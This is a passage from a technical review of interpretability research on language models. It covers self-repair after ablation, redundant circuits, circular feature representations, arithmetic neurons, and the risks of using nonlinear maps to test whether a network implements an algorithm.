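The spare *an* neurons were contributing all along. In other cases, later components change their output after an earlier one is removed, which researchers call self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, where three attention heads called *name movers* write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the right name, a logit difference of 2.57, changes by only 0.28 when all three are removed, because eight *backup* heads compensate. Removing the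 name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component adds to the correct token's logit by itself. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond. If a head directly adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

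McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, made this comparison for every layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later parts restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model repaired itself in these ways even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The self-repair must therefore have some cause other than dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected.

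Ablating an entire layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models, using ordinary text from the training distribution. They still found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the transformer produces logits. The output of a head that helps predict the right token usually points in the same direction as much of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by this smaller size enlarges what is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The logit falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a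 loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. The rescaling restores more than half of the head's effect without any other part of the network taking over its function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure a rough guide. The type of ablation also affects the result. Zeroing one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit on inputs where the head had been helping. They suggest either freezing the scaling factor during the test or avoiding zero ablation.

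They are not very worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so underestimating their importance by a large fraction often won't change which ones the search identifies. This is reassuring when repair is partial, but it doesn't help with the name movers, because removing them reduces the model's preference for the right name by only about a tenth.

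### Backups or brakes

A component can also look like a backup when it normally cancels part of another component's effect. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit drops by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this in the last MLP layer of several models. A few of these neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but which ones did so varied between prompts. On the tokens where repair was greatest in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16% of the time.

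Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all self-repair is of this kind. They studied how four chat models judge whether a factual statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of just switching these neurons off, the researchers moved their activations in steps, from the normal value (*λ* = 1), through the midpoint between the values for a true and a false version of the statement (*λ* = 0), to the value for the opposite version (*λ* = −1). At each step they measured how much a later unit supported the verdict, and they found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line,

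*E*(*λ*) = *c* + *γλ*.

Take a unit with *c* = 0.5 and *γ* = −2. In the normal model it contributes −1.5, which works against the verdict. At *λ* = 0 it contributes 0.5, and at *λ* = −1 it contributes 2.5. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, but someone who compared only the normal model with one ablated version would see the contribution change from negative to positive and might conclude that the ablation had activated a backup.

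Of 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 worked against the main neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* predicted the contributions at values in between, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear pattern, and all seven worked against the main heads.

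This is good evidence that many apparent backups respond gradually and were already at work. The claim that self-repair has a single explanation needs more support. The 81 units aren't a random sample, since their output weights all promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, after removing retrieval heads, which copy material from earlier in the text, one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, while other heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so. By the tenth removal almost no suppression was left, so this source of repair has a limit. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not increase the backups' contribution, so whatever triggers them must reach them less directly.

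Components often counteract one another even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. But this pattern is absent in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first found self-repair, so it can't be the only cause.

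A brake is usually easier to find than a dormant backup because removing it from the intact model makes the right answer more likely. A search that keeps only components that support the answer will miss the brake. A brake can also be undetectable in the intact model. If *c* were 2 in the example above, the unit would contribute exactly zero there.

### Two causal sets in Mamba-2

Redundancy can also make researchers too confident in a set of parts that passes its tests, because a different set may pass the same tests. Yavuz often found such alternatives within groups of 12 neurons. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) looked for alternative sets in Mamba-2, a language model without attention.

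A Mamba model carries a compressed state from one token to the next, and gates control how strongly each token writes to that state. In Mamba-2, a group of channels that shares one gate is called a head, although it is unrelated to an attention head. Some gates respond more strongly to boundary tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. Jiang and Zhang labelled a head a specialist if its gate signal rose well above its usual level at the start marker but not at the other kinds of token they tested, which included newlines. About 5% of the heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model qualified. Jiang and Zhang then selected the 254 heads with the highest activations, and only 13 of these were also specialists.

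The table shows how much more suppressing each set raised the model's loss, in nats, than suppressing random heads did. "Start" means the first eight tokens after the start marker, and "newline" means places where the next token is a newline.

| Model and target | Specialists | Most active heads | Specialists without shared heads | Most active without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
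| 1.3B, newline | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newline | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The specialists aren't the only heads that matter, since the most active heads had a larger effect in every row. But the evidence for two separate causal sets is weaker than the small overlap suggests. Without the shared heads, both sets still had an effect in only one of the four rows (last two columns). In the smaller model, suppressing the remaining specialists did less harm than suppressing random heads, so most of the specialists' effect there seems to depend on the 11 shared heads.

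Removing either set does a lot of harm. If the sets were redundant, so that each could do the whole job, removing one should do little harm, as when a network uses only the larger of two activations. The sets therefore look more like incomplete parts of one larger mechanism, or of several, than like two complete versions of the same one. Jiang and Zhang didn't test whether either set is sufficient on its own.

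The paper's other main result is that the gate signal used to find the specialist heads was a useful label for heads that matter but carried little of their effect. Changing the signal moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Suppressing the specialists also made the larger model fail all 30 trials of finding a planted fact in a text of about a thousand tokens. It passed all 30 normally and when a random set of heads was suppressed instead.

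Jiang and Zhang report that the mismatch between label and mechanism doesn't appear in the older Mamba-1, in which every channel has its own gate, or in four Pythia transformers. They suspect that sharing a gate causes the mismatch, but other differences between the models could be responsible. The Mamba-1 result is also less clear because, in the largest Mamba-1 model, suppressing non-specialist channels with similarly high gate activity also reduced retrieval to zero.

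### Counting every explanation

In a large model, nobody can check every alternative to a proposed circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses networks small enough to check them all. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran each of the network's possible circuits without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neuron's activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

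The total is probably higher than the number of distinct mechanisms. If a circuit works, adding a connection that does nothing gives another circuit that works. Running a circuit alone also puts its neurons in states that the intact network might never produce, so a circuit can get the right answers even if the network doesn't normally use it.

Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, while another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". In a second search, Méloux and colleagues picked two algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. They required that changing an intermediate result in the network have exactly the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. They found 159 ways to meet this requirement, including some for each algorithm.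 Even a perfect score on interventions therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or where.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained the networks on various logic gates, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because less capacity was left over. Language models perform many more tasks, which might limit the alternatives, but they are also much larger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger. The researchers also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't confined to logic gates.

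### Searching for the other sets

The obvious remedy is to ablate components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. A shortlist of 200 neurons has a manageable 19,900 pairs, but if the neurons were chosen by their individual effects, the shortlist may already exclude the redundant ones. Testing every subset is practical only for very small groups. The six *an* neurons have 64 subsets, while the 42 neurons that support multiplication have about 4.4 trillion.

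A cheaper approach is to remove the parts one already knows about and see what becomes important. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. For a known set *S* and each candidate *u*, they calculate

score(*u*) = effect of removing *u* once *S* is gone − effect of removing *u* while *S* is present.

The effect here is the size of the change in the model's predictions, with more weight on tokens that were already likely. Subtracting the second term excludes components that matter equally in both situations. Each candidate needs two tests, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates rather than the number of pairs.

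No score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a backup from a useless component, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can both have zero activation, zero gradient and no effect when removed. The difference appears only once the main component is removed.

After the three name movers were removed from the Mary-and-John circuit, a ranking of the other 141 heads separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, gave an AUC of only 0.40, so the method responds to *which* heads are missing and not just to how badly the model is disrupted. The top of the ranking still included heads that aren't known backups. Adding the selected heads to the circuit cut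 a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half of the gap.

The method needs a good set to remove. In the example of the larger activation, ablating one unit at a time wouldn't suggest either as a starting point, but a direct-effect score or attribution might. If the known set is wrong, as in the control with three other heads, the results can be useless.

Jiang and Zhang recommend a different check for sets found by a probe, which is to select a second set by another method and then ablate the parts unique to each set. This takes two extra ablation runs. It would have shown that the Mamba-2 specialists were not the only parts involved. Failing to find a rival set this way is weak evidence that none exists, because two selection methods can easily miss the same parts.

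After finding that a large group of units matters, researchers may want to know whether one unit dominates it. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) ablate a group, split it in two if the effect is large enough, and continue down to single units. The units are coordinates of an MLP block's output, not its hidden neurons.

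An experiment on Qwen2-7B used arithmetic questions that the model normally gets right. Ablating 475 coordinates in an early layer reduced accuracy to 1% or less. Ablating one half of these coordinates left accuracy above 80%, while ablating the other half reduced it to almost zero. Ablating only one coordinate from that second half reduced accuracy to 3% or less, so nearly all of the group's effect could come from that coordinate.

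A late layer showed overlap instead. On one set of questions, ablating a group of 860 coordinates made 61% of the answers wrong. Ablating one of them alone made 57% wrong, and ablating another made 46% wrong. If ablating the whole group disrupts every answer that ablating either coordinate disrupts, the two must both disrupt at least 42% of the answers (57 + 46 − 61). Sovrano and colleagues also describe another pair in that layer as overlapping, but on the questions it affected most, the two coordinates disrupted 19% and 21% of answers and their group disrupted 40%. The group's total equals the sum of the two, as one would expect if they affect different questions. To distinguish overlap from separate effects, one has to check which questions each coordinate disrupts.

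For correct answers in this model, halving found all 48 of the strongest coordinates and 120 of the 160 above the chosen threshold, using about 2% of the ablations an exhaustive search needed. It found only 11 of the 168 coordinates whose removal turns a wrong answer into a right one, because removing a whole group can hide the benefit of removing one member.

Halving also fails on redundant units. If the two units from the opening example end up in different halves, their group has an effect but neither half does, so the search stops without finding either unit. A researcher who notices this pattern can still infer that the group contains redundancy, since otherwise at least one half would have an effect.

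### Whether there has to be one answer

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that researchers don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give identical predictions. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit will secure it, since it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

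The pragmatic view is reasonable for many purposes. Someone who wants to steer a model needs only one set of parts that works, and the existence of another set does no harm. The comparison with mechanics fits circuits less well, because two circuits that agree on every normal input can behave differently once someone edits the network. For example, deleting one may leave the other working.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking for a single sufficient set when there may be several. Once researchers fix the prompts, the kind of ablation, the layers and the threshold, the network has a definite list of smallest sufficient sets, though the list may be long. For the larger of two activations, the list has two entries, each containing one unit. The complete list doesn't determine which algorithm the parts carry out, and nobody can compile it for a large model, but a partial list, like the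 one for the *an* neurons, is more informative than any single set.

The list of sufficient sets also determines which removals switch a behaviour off. Within a given scope, a removal destroys the behaviour only if it breaks every sufficient set, because any set left intact is still enough. Knowing one sufficient set may therefore tell us very little about how to disable the behaviour. In the subset tests on Llama's *an* rule, two neurons were enough to produce the right prediction, but disrupting it required removing three.

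## When the mechanism is not a list of units

Even a complete list of sufficient sets would only identify the parts of a mechanism. In some computations, each part's effect depends so heavily on the others that no score for a single unit or direction describes the computation.

### Two inputs that matter only together

Take two units, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The output *y* is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it with two ReLU neurons,

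*n*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *n*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), *y* = *n*₁ − 2*n*₂.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Although *x*₁ and *x*₂ together determine *y* completely, *y* is 1 half the time whether *x*₁ is 0 or 1. The correlation between *x*₁ and *y* is therefore zero, as is the difference in means, and the same holds for *x*₂. Any ranking based on association puts both inputs level with units unrelated to the output. A linear regression on both inputs does no better, because its best prediction is always ½.

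Researchers can learn more from interventions, but only if they ignore the sign of the effects. On these inputs, XOR equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, and its gradient with respect to *x*₁ is 1 − 2*x*₂, which is 1 when *x*₂ is 0, −1 when *x*₂ is 1, and zero on average. Likewise, patching in the opposite value of *x*₁ always flips the output, raising it half the time and lowering it the other half. A researcher who averages these effects over many prompts will therefore discard both inputs, unless they average the sizes and ignore the signs. Even then, the size doesn't describe what *x*₁ does, because that depends on *x*₂. For example, *x*₁ has no effect if *x*₂ is set to its average value of ½, because the expression then always equals ½.

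One layer later, a linear probe can read *y* perfectly from the two neurons, but ranking the neurons by their correlation with *y* can still mislead. The correlation is −0.58 for *n*₂ and zero for *n*₁, although the output would never be 1 without *n*₁.

Othello-GPT is a real example, since the colour of a disc is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

### One coordinate of a circle

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Sunday at angle zero. Day number *d*, counting from Sunday as 0, has the coordinates

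(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)).

If a researcher keeps only the cosine, Sunday is the only day with a unique value. Monday and Saturday share the value 0.62, Tuesday and Friday share −0.22, and Wednesday and Thursday share −0.90.

Patching one coordinate can also mislead. Copying Friday's cosine into Monday's activation gives the point (−0.22, 0.78), at an angle of 106 degrees. Friday is at 257 degrees and Tuesday at 103, so the patch moves Monday almost to Tuesday. A researcher who expected the answer to change to Friday would probably conclude that the direction has nothing to do with weekdays.

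A different axis can separate all seven days. If the researcher tilts it by about 13 degrees, the days spread out along it in the order Sunday, Monday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Thursday. But moving one day forward is then sometimes a step to the right and sometimes a step to the left. On the circle it is always the same rotation, and calculating a rotation takes both coordinates:

cos(*θ* + *φ*) = cos *θ* cos *φ* − sin *θ* sin *φ*.

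The remedy is to treat the whole plane as one component and patch both coordinates together. DAS, which learns directions for patching, can do this if the researcher allows it two directions instead of one. Finding out which directions belong together is harder.

### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. Its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle, are uncorrelated but not independent, because each cosine leaves at most two possible sines.

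Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help find multidimensional features such as circles, although no single SAE feature corresponds to one. An SAE could describe a circle with two directions, but both would have to be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will instead learn many similar directions within the circle's plane. They therefore grouped SAE features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. They found circles for days and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

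They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They concluded that the models compute with the circles, and that the weekday circle represents time continuously, so a point between two days has a meaning. Later research has questioned both conclusions.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) examined the activations between those for the days of the week, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. When they changed the activation at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why an earlier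 study found continuous behaviour.

If the gaps stood for times of day, the activation for "late on Monday" should lie between those for Monday and Tuesday. Clock times shifted the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the prompt asked for an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. A change of the same size along a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

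Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete concept, so colours, for example, might behave differently. They are also unsure how reliably a weak response to small changes identifies the activations that a network normally produces. Still, their result is a good reason to be careful with fitted curves, because a curve through seven real activations may run mostly through regions that the network never uses. If it does, patching along it has the same problem as any intervention that puts the network in an unusual state.

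### Counting characters

Some curved representations stand for a quantity that increases step by step. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compare the total with the line width.

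Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional space. A family of sparse features divides the curve into stretches, with each feature active over a range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which brings out how much room is left on the line, and the final decision depends on a linear boundary. Interventions supported this account.

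A list of the features would be accurate but would leave out most of the mechanism. It would show that one feature is active at around 40 characters and another at around 50, but the model's method depends on the order of these features along the curve and on what the heads do to the whole curve. Ablating one feature would probably disturb only the counts in its range, so the feature could look like a specialised detector for lines of a certain length. The number of features listed may also depend on the size of the dictionary, which does not affect the curve.

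### Addition with 28 neurons

Computations with a distributed code can still take place in a small part of a network. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents months on a circle and might instead have rotated August halfway round.

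Using DAS, they followed the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer through the layers at the last position of the prompt. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, patching either of the first two succeeded over 95% of the time. After this block, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer began to work. Weekdays, hours and ordinary sums followed the same pattern. Probes found a circle for the answer only from layers 22 to 25 onwards, several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

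This alone would not be conclusive, because DAS can find directions that work through a dormant pathway. But Feucht and colleagues also patched between tasks. Copying the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and such patches gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this point, although both correspond to September and would have the same position on a 12-month circle. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the right sum and failed only to convert it to a month.

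They searched layer 18 for the neurons responsible by selecting those whose output vectors lie largely within the subspace for the sum. There were 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in the MLP block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. Most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the selection probably missed a few neurons. The 28 neurons are sufficient only within that block, because the rest of the network brings the two numbers to the last position and turns the sum into an answer.

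The code in which these neurons write the sum is spread over several circles. For a sum *s* and a period *T*, the coordinates are

(cos(2π*s*/*T*), sin(2π*s*/*T*)),

with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit the decimal system, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24. To see why several are useful, suppose that the score of each candidate answer *n* is the sum of cos(2π(*n* − *s*)/*T*) over all six periods, which is highest when *n* equals *s*. If *s* is 14, the wave with period 100 is only 0.002 lower at 15 than at 14, too little to separate them reliably, but the wave with period 2 is lower by 2. At 24, the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 are as high as at 14, and the longer ones make the difference. No single circle identifies the answer.

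A single neuron also may not point to the right place on its circle. For the period of 5, the number 14 should give a remainder of 4. If one neuron's output points to remainder 3 and another's, equally strong, points to remainder 0, their sum points to 4, which lies halfway between them on a circle of five points. Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period combine this way, each contributing an arrow whose length depends on its activation.

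A ranking can find many of these neurons, as attribution did in the earlier comparison, but explaining the computation requires sorting them by period and adding up their outputs. Two of the neurons have a period of 2. One is active mainly when one number is even and the other is odd, and the second mainly when both are even. Zeroing only these two neurons shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected from this account.

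### A code or a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic neurons differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025). They argued that a language model does sums with a "bag of heuristics". Each important neuron detects a simple pattern, for example that one of the numbers lies in a certain range or that the result has a certain remainder, and raises the logits of the answers that fit. No neuron is reliable on its own, but the correct answer fits more of the patterns than any other. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, and they don't carry out an overall algorithm.

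The two accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron that is active when the sum is odd would count as a heuristic, and in both accounts the answer comes from adding many contributions. They differ on whether the patterns form a system. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found evidence that they do. A neuron whose activation repeats with a certain period as the sum increases often promotes answers spaced by that period. But the model's final logits also generally favored smaller answers, which periodic waves alone would not produce.

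Feucht and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained linear probes for the sines and cosines on addition prompts only, then used the probes' directions to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, although they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. They think this may mean that the periodic features alone cannot fully override later computation.

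The periodic account is more informative where it applies, because it predicts both when each neuron is active and what the neurons' contributions add up to. But the detailed evidence for its neurons comes from one layer of one model, so heuristics could still describe other layers or operations better.

### Facts with many contributors

In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argue that models recall facts by adding several partial contributions, even though recall involves no obvious calculation. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components promote things connected with the Colosseum, whether or not they are countries, while others promote countries in general. The right answer, Italy, is the one that both kinds promote.

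Made-up numbers show what this does to a ranking:

| Contribution to the logit | Rome | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| From components that respond to "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From components that respond to "country" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Researchers often rank components by their effect on a logit difference. The components that respond to "country" account for the whole difference between Italy and Rome but none of the difference between Italy and France, which comes entirely from the other components. Both rankings are correct, but each gives a score of zero to components the model needs to tell Italy from the other alternative.

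Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. This is encouraging for understanding how a model arrives at an answer, but less helpful for deciding where to stop on a ranked list, because neurons further down may be just as relevant as those at the top, only weaker.

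Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, and distributed recall may also help to explain why. Dormant pathways are one possible reason. Another is that an edit doesn't have to change whatever produced the original answer. Suppose twenty components each contribute 0.1 to the logit difference between the original answer and the new one, for a total of 2. An edit that adds 3 to the new answer's logit will succeed at any layer where it can write to the residual stream, and it will leave all twenty components unchanged. If a reworded question activates those components but not the edit, the original answer will return.

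### Connections that serve no purpose

Even when every unit is easy to interpret, the connections between units can give a false picture of the mechanism. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a transcoder, which imitates the MLP block with a larger set of sparse features, and calculated how strongly each token, position and feature acts on each feature or output token through the residual stream. They call these strengths virtual weights because the model doesn't store them separately. Each depends on what one unit writes to the stream and what another reads from it.

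The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million virtual weights from the current token directly to the next one. The stream has only 256 dimensions, so the two matrices that determine them contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, and getting the useful ones right leaves others at values that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

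One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. There is no rule behind this connection, although a researcher reading the weights might look for one.

To separate such weights from useful ones, they measure how much each weight affects the output. Let *a* be the list of amounts that a weight adds to the logits and *p* the model's probabilities for the next token. The weight's *effectiveness* is

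½ E[Var*ₚ*(*a*)],

where the variance gives each token a weight equal to its probability, and the average is over the training text. This approximates the KL divergence that removing the weight would cause. If a weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001, the result is 0.000045 nats. Adding only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026, nearly 600 times as much. A large weight can therefore be harmless if its target is never a plausible next token. *Helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for weights that make predictions worse.

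The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token, and it was harmful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. One feature was active almost only on newlines, but its largest positive inputs came from the token's position in the text, so a ranking by weight would have put position first. A separate path through the attention heads nearly cancelled these inputs, and the two together amounted to a roughly constant term. Strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens mattered more, because they meant that the feature needed much more input from attention to become active on those tokens than on a newline.

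Discarding the ineffective weights helps, but many remain. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of a random sample of the 331 million virtual weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million, and the explanation would then have more parts than the model has parameters.

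They suspect the problem is the choice of units. For example, tokens could fall into groups such as languages or parts of speech, and a few connections between groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. This is plausible, but nobody has yet found such units for this model, even though it is very small.

### What happens without the limit to straight lines

A single direction can't represent a circle and a weighted sum can't compute XOR, so one option is to allow nonlinear methods, which can also recover features from fewer dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to read back every combination of nonzero features with a single linear map grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. With a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present.

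An unrestricted map causes problems when researchers use it to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. In such a test, the researcher translates an activation *h* into the algorithm's variables with a map *φ*, replaces one variable with its value on another input, and translates the result back with the inverse of *φ*. The test counts as a success if the network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. DAS follows the same steps but restricts *φ* to rotations of the activation space.

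Now let *φ* be any invertible function, and suppose that the network has a different activation for every input. Then *φ* can map each activation to the values that the algorithm's variables should have on that input. Replacing a variable may produce a combination of values that no input has, but *φ* can assign this combination to an unused activation for which the network gives the predicted answer. As long as such activations exist, the test can succeed whatever the network does, because *φ* itself encodes the algorithm.

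In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also tested language models whose random weights left them unable to do the Mary-and-John task. With a flexible enough map, these models still passed every test for whether they implemented an algorithm for that task.

A search limited to linear maps can miss a real mechanism, but one that allows arbitrary maps can find a mechanism the network doesn't have. Shi and colleagues give another reason not to treat decoding a variable as proof that the network uses it. For some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to be able to compute any task in the family than a layer needs to store all the answers. A powerful decoder may therefore recover a variable from a layer even though the later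 layers would be too narrow to compute with it.

A reasonable compromise is to allow only a limited kind of map, choose it before running the test, and try the same procedure on a network with random weights. The work on addition is a good example to follow. Its probes are linear in the activations, and the only nonlinear step is converting the sum into sines and cosines with a few fixed periods. The probes also had to work on tasks they were not trained on, such as questions about months, for which a lookup table fitted to addition prompts would have no entries.
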